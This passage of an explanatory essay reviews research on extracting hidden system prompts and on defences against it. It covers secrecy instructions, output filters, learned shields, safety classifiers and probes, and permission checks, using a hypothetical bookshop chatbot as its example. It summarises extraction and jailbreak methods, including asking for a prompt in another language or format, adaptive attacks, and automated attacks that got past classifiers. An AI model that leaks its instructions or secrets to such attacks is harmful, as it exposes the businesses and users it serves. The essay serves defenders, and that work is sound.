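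Kerckhoffs's objection doesn't rule out this purpose, because a prompt can be worth hiding even if hiding it doesn't make the model more secure. Partial protection is also more useful against a competitor, who needs a good copy of the whole prompt, than against a jailbreaker, who may need only the sentence about teachers.

### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

The cheapest defence is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with prompts they had written themselves. They compared a plain instruction with a detailed one that described the attack techniques in their own catalogue, how to recognise them and how to respond. The table shows how similar the text JustAsk recovered was to the real prompt:

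| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0%, but most of that came from Grok, and without it the reduction would have been about 3%. The detailed instruction reduced average similarity by 18.4% and helped on all four models. However, the defenders knew all of the attacker's techniques in advance, which is an unusual advantage.

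Li and colleagues also tested an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and concluded that it greatly weakened all the attacks. Their main subject was agents, but they ran this test on a chatbot based on GPT-4o:

| Attack | Key terms recovered, no instruction | Key terms, with instruction | Similarity, no instruction | Similarity, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraHerO | 49.9% | 14.6% | 81.4% | 72.6% |
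| Asking the model to continue its prompt's opening words | 24.9% | 14.8% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| T-GPS | 19.8% | 12.8% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Direct request | 13.4% | 2.7% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| PRSA | 5.4% | 7.4% | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| output2prompt | 1.1% | 1.8% | 42.4% | 43.2% |

The conclusion is too broad, because two of the six attacks, PRSA and output2prompt, did slightly better when the assistant was told not to reveal its instructions. Both get the assistant to describe itself and infer the prompt from its answers rather than asking for it, so the order gives the model little reason to refuse. Neither attack recovered much of the prompt either way.

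The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because the studies emphasise different measures. ExtraHerO lost 71% of the key terms it had recovered, but its similarity score fell by only 11%, close to the 6% fall in the JustAsk test. As in the tests on agents, a nearly empty answer could still score fairly high on similarity. With the instruction in place, the direct request recovered under 3% of the key terms but scored 49% on similarity.

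A small percentage fall in similarity can therefore reflect a larger loss of useful detail. Suppose a generic description of an AI assistant would have scored 0.5 in the JustAsk test. The plain instruction would have removed about 20% of the attack's gain above that score, and the detailed one about 60%. The true starting score is unknown, so these figures only illustrate how much the estimated loss depends on it.

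The attacks also differed. JustAsk changes its technique when one fails, while Li and colleagues note that none of the attacks they tested was designed to get past a defence. The studies used different models and worded the instruction differently, and either difference could have affected the results.

Such instructions don't seem to achieve much in practice. About half of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' survey had one. Applications with an instruction might still have leaked less often than others, but even if all 136 applications that didn't leak had one, the leak rate among applications with an instruction would be about 80%.

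### Filters, shields and learned prompts

A developer can also check replies for text from the prompt. Zhang and Ippolito tested a filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. At Harbour Lane, this would stop the assistant from reciting its rules in English. It would also block a harmless recommendation of a study guide for "a teacher preparing a lesson", because those five words are in the prompt. A customer who asked for the rules in French would still get them.

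Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, compared this filter with Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, which adds a short protective text, or shield, to the end of the system prompt. A language model searches for the most effective wording, proposing five shields at a time. The researchers test each shield against 50 extraction queries, then show the model the ten best so far, with their scores, and ask for better ones.

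Each query gets a score s between 0 and 1 for how much of the prompt's wording appears, in the right order, in the reply. The leakage score for the shield is

L = (1/10) × ln(e^(10s₁) + e^(10s₂) + … + e^(10s₅₀))

This formula gives most weight to the most successful query. L rises from 0.39 when all 50 queries fail completely to 1.00 when one recovers the whole prompt and the other 49 recover nothing. An ordinary average would rise only from 0 to 0.02. The search also penalises any shield that makes the assistant's answers to normal questions noticeably worse.

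The researchers then tested the finished shields on queries that the search hadn't used, including a set that asked for the prompt in another language. The table shows how often a judge model found a full paraphrase of the prompt in the reply, for 30 prompts typical of real applications:

| Queries | Defence | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
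| Standard | Plain instruction | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Standard | Five-word filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Standard | Shield | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| In another language | None | 35% | 59% | 17% |
| In another language | Five-word filter | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| In another language | Shield | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The filter worked well against standard queries on two of the models but barely helped against requests for a translation. The shield worked against both kinds of query, and with it the assistants' answers to ordinary questions stayed about as close to a set of reference answers as before.

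These results are good for a text-only defence, but they somewhat overstate how well it works. The percentages are averages over 59 queries. At 5%, about three of the 59 would work on a typical prompt, and an attacker needs only one. The judge also counted a reply as a leak only if it kept the full meaning of the prompt. If the Harbour Lane assistant revealed only the exception for teachers, the judge would count that as a success for the shield.

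The attacks were also static, meaning nobody read a shield and wrote a query to defeat it. Jawad and Brunel leave multi-turn conversations to future work. Nasr and colleagues found that published defences against other attacks often looked strong until someone attacked them adaptively.

A more radical approach is to replace the wording of the system prompt with learned numbers that steer the model in a similar way, so that it has no readable text to recite. Yang and colleagues tested two such methods, PromptObfuscation and SysVec. On three small open models, a judge rated their leakage between 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5 to 7 for four defences that use ordinary text. But the assistants also became less useful, scoring between 4.0 and 5.3 out of 10 for their answers to normal questions, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 with the text-based defences.

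Yang and colleagues' method, AREA, is designed to avoid this loss. It keeps the written prompt, including an instruction not to reveal it, and adds learned numbers after that instruction to keep the model's attention on it. They report about the same protection as the other two methods, with usefulness more than 33% higher on average. All three methods require access to the model's internals, so Harbour Lane could use them only if the company it rents from offered them.

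### The case for publishing

xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It said that the public would now be able to review every change and comment on it, and that it hoped this would strengthen people's trust in Grok.

Outside reviewers can find bad rules in a system prompt, as Salvaggio did in criticising the line in Grok's prompt about the words "teenage" and "girl", but they can't make a company remove them. Review also works only if competent people read the prompt, and while many people study Grok's, hardly anyone would study the prompt of a bookshop's chatbot.

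Users also benefit from knowing the rules. DALL-E 3's hidden prompt had ChatGPT silently replace people's names, so a user whose picture came out wrong couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the request or followed a hidden instruction. At Harbour Lane, an honest teacher who is told "No spoilers here!" will probably give up, because they don't know that the shop makes an exception for teachers. While the rule stays secret, the exception mostly benefits people who extract the prompt or are willing to guess.

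Publishing a system prompt makes a company more accountable, but readers can't easily tell whether the published text is complete or current. The best available check is to extract the prompt and compare the two, as Zheng and colleagues did with Grok. If a company made extraction impossible, its claims about its prompt would be harder to verify.

The main objection to publishing system prompts is that attackers can read them too. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a longer attack, and the prompts they recovered from commercial assistants included the scope of content filters and rules against jailbreaks. Publishing a prompt gives this information to every attacker, including those who lack the skill to extract it, and the developer loses the chance to notice extraction attempts.

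Publishing a system prompt helps attackers little if they could extract it in a few messages anyway. It helps them most when nobody has yet extracted the prompt and nothing else enforces its rules.

Developers can disclose some of what a system prompt says and keep the rest secret. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the company's public statement of how the model should behave, Claude can keep a business's system prompt confidential but should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. Harbour Lane could do something similar by posting a short notice that its assistant reveals endings only to teachers, so that customers would know the rule without competitors seeing the prompt's wording.

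The notice would also tell every customer what to claim, so the shop would need to set up the school login before posting it.

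## Which protections still work once the prompt is known?

Suppose Harbour Lane publishes its whole system prompt, including the exception for teachers. Measures to hide the prompt are then useless. Adding sterner warnings to it probably won't help much, because adaptive attackers have got past most defences of that kind. The shop could instead check the assistant's answers before customers see them, or run a separate classifier that looks for forbidden content. It could rent a model better trained to follow developers' rules, or let ordinary code decide matters such as who counts as a teacher.

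### Filtering out an exact string

The simplest output filter is a program that searches each answer for fixed strings and blocks any answer that contains one. Suppose the assistant can look things up in a staff handbook that includes the discount code TIDEPOOL-7. If a customer persuades the model to print the code, a filter that searches for that string will still block the answer. This works even if the customer has read the system prompt, because the filter takes no instructions from the conversation.

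In the purple experiment by Kim and colleagues, every trained model and every input defence failed most of the time against an attack designed for it. No attack can get a forbidden answer past a filter that rejects any answer containing "purple", because an answer is forbidden exactly when it contains that word.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested filtering against a persistent attacker. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to run a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, including a login token. A second copy of the model wrote ten attacks per round and used the chatbot's replies to improve them. The researchers tested nine configurations of the chatbot's defences with more than 20,000 attacks in total.

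Each reply scored 0.3 for every secret it contained, 0.1 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for every run of seven or more consecutive words from the prompt. The table shows when each configuration first scored at least 0.9, the equivalent of giving away all three secrets:

| Defence | First score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| Screening the user's messages | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Round 49 |
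| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Prompt wording that ranks the developer above the user | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | Not in 500 rounds (highest score 0.1) |
| Output filter alone | Not in 500 rounds (no leaks) |
| Everything, including the output filter | Not in 500 rounds (no leaks) |

Only the two configurations with an output filter had no leaks. Deep and colleagues ran each three more times and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the count for each configuration. Without the filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but never a secret.

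The filter's perfect record was close to inevitable because it blocked replies that contained text from the prompt, and replies were scored on whether they contained such text. A reply that encoded or paraphrased a secret could have passed the filter and still scored zero. The researchers acknowledge this. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells such testing.

This experiment shows that a filter can enforce an exact rule on a model that has stopped following it. It can't show how well a filter works once the prompt is public, because the attacker hadn't read the system prompt, and an attacker who had would already have known the secrets.

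Deep and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless replies the filter blocked, but the scoring suggests it may have blocked some. The chatbot's name alone would have counted as a leak, so no reply containing it got through in any of those attacks. If the filter was responsible, a customer who asked the chatbot its name would also have received no answer.

Attackers can also check their guesses by seeing what a filter blocks, as some teams did in the SaTML contest. A shop can reduce this problem by using long random codes, which leave too many possibilities to guess.

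Developers also have to know what to filter for. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a security test of a company's customer support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself, and its system prompt stayed secret through more than 200 attempts. But when the testers asked for answers in a different format, it disclosed its tool calls, internal documents and the output of its safety classifier. A filter that searched only for the system prompt's wording would have missed all of this. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix, but the filter would have to cover everything the assistant handles.

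### When nobody can list the forbidden answers

Harbour Lane can't protect endings by blocking a list of strings, because there are too many ways to describe the last page of *Great Expectations*. A filter would have to classify answers by their meaning, and it would let some spoilers through and block some innocent remarks about Pip's childhood.

A benchmark can hide a filter's weaknesses when both use the same definition of harm. Kim and colleagues tested Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, as a filter on a standard test of toxic language. The test also uses Perspective API to decide what is toxic, so the filter was bound to get a perfect score. Without the filter, five models gave toxic answers between 32% and 92.1% of the time. With it, the rate fell to zero on all five, and scores on a reading-comprehension test didn't change.

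The choice of classifier also determines how many good answers the filter rejects. With a different harm classifier as the filter, Llama-2-chat's score on the reading test fell from 51.7% to 16.8%, because the filter rejected nearly two-thirds of its answers. That classifier's definition of harm was evidently a poor fit for ordinary answers. "Instructions for crimes" is hard to define, as "spoilers" is, because a locksmith's manual and a burglar's guide may contain the same paragraph.

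Filtering also delays the response, because a program that checks complete answers can't show the customer any text until the model has finished writing. Kim and colleagues suggest checking the text as the model writes it, as some of the classifiers below do.

### Classifiers and probes

A classifier for a vague category learns from examples. It gives each message or answer a score, and the application blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

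Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The list might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

An attacker learns little about such a classifier from a published system prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain the classifier's rules or threshold. A forger might get an answer from the Harbour Lane assistant by posing as a collector, but a classifier could still recognise that answer as a guide to forgery. However, classifiers are also trained models, so an attacker may be able to fool them too.

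Nasr and colleagues attacked four commercial and open-source detectors that check text for prompt injections. Their adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker received each detector's confidence score, which many real services don't reveal. But people in the contest also got past the detectors, with 123 successful attacks even under the strictest setting. Lowering the detectors' thresholds would cause more false alarms, and they already raised more than the other defences in the study. Nasr and colleagues still consider the detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

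Those detectors are small models that look for suspicious input. Anthropic's newer system also examines the answer alongside the question that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had beaten the older version by disguising answers so that they looked harmless on their own. However, two attacks of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other, so a successful attacker might have received worse instructions.

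Running a second language model on every conversation is expensive, so the newer system starts with a probe. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. A linear probe multiplies each number x by a weight w learned from examples, then adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where b is a constant, also learned. The model has already computed the numbers, so this extra step costs almost nothing. In Anthropic's system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score for that traffic is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

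Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make four versions of the system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the older system |
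|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, attackers found one serious vulnerability but no "universal" jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The final version refused one real request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals was lower.

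The evidence that the final version costs less than the older system is stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. If the two had been equally vulnerable, the attackers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. They would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that each query was equally likely to uncover one.

An automated attack has since got past such classifiers. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, report that it worked against Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took place in November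 2025, the month before the trial of the final version on real traffic, so it may have faced an earlier system.

The number of queries is a bigger obstacle to an attacker than the cost, which is low. The companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans, but an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many blocked requests. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring patterns across many requests as well as judging each one.

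The same attack needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier that the researchers built by prompting a small OpenAI model. A shop that wants to block spoilers is more likely to have this kind of classifier, since the companies' own classifiers cover dangers such as biological weapons.

### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google trained and tested to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, a category where harmless and harmful requests look alike. The probes examined only the user's input, so they couldn't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

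The table compares the probe the researchers chose with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, and with the probe that missed the fewest disguised attacks:

| Outcome | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Most sensitive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed "adaptive" attacks | 42.5% | 20.7% | 3.9% |
| Missed well-known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
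| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 17.5% |
| False alarms on ordinary requests with very long documents | 1.2% | 0.7% | 44.0% |

The chosen probe did well against jailbreaks that were already public, but missed more than two-fifths of the attacks in the "adaptive" test. Many of the missed attacks would probably have succeeded, since the researchers used an automatic judge to check that the model's answers were harmful. The test was also fairly gentle, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request only once and didn't revise it after failures. An attacker who kept trying might do better.

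The most sensitive probe caught nearly all of these attacks, but it also flagged 44% of ordinary requests that came with very long documents. That false alarm rate is too high for a commercial coding assistant. Because real attacks are very rare, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the thresholds.

Combining the methods worked better than either alone. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than with Flash alone, but the margins of error overlapped. The combination also ran at a small fraction of Flash's cost. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, though their findings have helped Google deploy probes in Gemini.

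### The latest results from developers

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code that exploited one. The report prompted the US export controls mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would perform against a new one.

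*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a programmer who triggers a false alarm gets a weaker assistant instead of a refusal. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company adjusted its biology classifier to block many fewer harmless questions than at the model's launch.

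*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test comparing several companies' safeguards. The independent nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons.

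| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The test measured each model's refusal training and classifiers together, so we can't credit the classifiers alone with the difference. An attack that worked on half the requests in an area would not have counted. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. All four companies have since released newer models or may have changed their safeguards, so the ranking may be out of date.

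### Training a model to rank instructions

Companies also train models to follow the developer when the developer and the user disagree. In some training examples, for instance, the developer forbids spoilers and the user says the rule no longer applies, and the model learns to keep following the rule.

Better training of this kind could help against a customer who has read Harbour Lane's prompt and tells the assistant to ignore it. It wouldn't help against a customer who falsely claims to be a teacher, because an assistant that believes the claim and reveals the ending is following the shop's instructions.

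The closest tests are of StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train models to follow trusted instructions and ignore instructions in other text, such as a web page. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack beat StruQ in every case they tried. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks nearly always got past it. Many of the successful attacks imitated system messages. These methods protect against planted text rather than the user's own messages, so the results may not apply exactly when the user is the attacker.

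Further training on known attacks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kim and colleagues took their models trained to avoid the word "purple" and retrained them on attack strings that had made them say it. The retrained models avoided the word every time on new strings from the same search. But when the researchers searched again using the retrained models, the defence success rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. They ignored any loss of helpfulness, discarding only models that had obviously broken down, for example by giving the same answer to everything.

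Some models resist for longer than others. Deep and colleagues put three secrets in the prompts of three models with normal safety settings and no added defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal them all in one reply. But each model also wrote the attacks against itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

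### Permissions in ordinary code

Harbour Lane's most reliable option is to have its own software, rather than the model, decide who may do what. Suppose the assistant can look up orders. When it requests order 4417, the shop's software can check whether that order belongs to the logged-in customer, and return nothing if it doesn't. This check still works if the customer has read the prompt, learned the tool's exact name and convinced the assistant that they own the shop, because none of this changes the account number attached to their login.

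The check has to use information that the customer can't supply through the conversation. If the software accepts an account number that the model passes along, a customer can give the model someone else's. The software also has to enforce its decision, not just warn the model. In Claude Code, the main model treated a warning as a false alarm.

Code can control what the assistant does and which documents it receives, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. With the school login described earlier, a false claim to be a teacher would no longer match any exception, but another jailbreak might still get the model to reveal the ending of *Great Expectations*. For a new novel that wasn't in the training data, the shop could do better by giving the last chapter only to assistants serving verified teachers, so the other assistants would have no ending to reveal.

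Deep and colleagues recommend moving sensitive operations into separate software, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence is Nakash and colleagues' test of a shop agent with a tool for verifying customers. Their attacker rarely beat the agent when it ran on GPT-4o, but succeeded much more often when it ran on Qwen2.5-70B. The model still had to use the tool properly, so a check that runs automatically should do better.

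Such checks can also turn away honest people. A retired teacher who runs a reading group may have no school account, so the assistant would refuse to discuss endings with them, however good their reasons. The software that runs the checks may also have ordinary bugs. And an identity check doesn't stop a prompt injection from misusing permissions the customer really has.

### Writing and testing a prompt

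Developers should keep passwords and access keys out of system prompts. This advice has the best evidence behind it, because all three models in Deep and colleagues' comparison eventually revealed their secrets. Recent flagship models withheld a random code from Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' agent. But if other software holds the key, an attacker can't extract it from the model, so there is little reason to rely on the model to keep it secret.

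A prompt also shouldn't grant exceptions that depend on something the model can't verify. The argument for this is strong, but nobody appears to have tested it by comparing the same assistant with and without such an exception. The closest evidence comes from Nakash and colleagues, whose attacker succeeded less often against the airline's agent when the attacker couldn't invent false premises. Harbour Lane could remove the exception for teachers, though the assistant would then refuse real teachers too, or it could limit the exception to users who sign in through the school login.

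Testers should have the full system prompt. As described earlier, Kim and colleagues' one-sentence prompt forbidding the word "purple" worked well on Llama-2-chat against attacks developed without knowledge of the prompt, but almost never against attacks developed with it. A developer who tested only the first kind of attack would have badly overestimated the protection.

Knowing how other defences work also helps attackers. MELON, for example, failed more often once the attacker knew how it worked. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system.

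Short tests can mislead even when the testers know everything about the defence. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the defence with security rules at both ends of the prompt had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 after 277. Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a selection of tasks and defences. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

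Harbour Lane's testers should also ask many ordinary questions about books and count how many the assistant wrongly refuses. Otherwise the shop might choose a filter that stops every spoiler only by blocking most discussion of plots.
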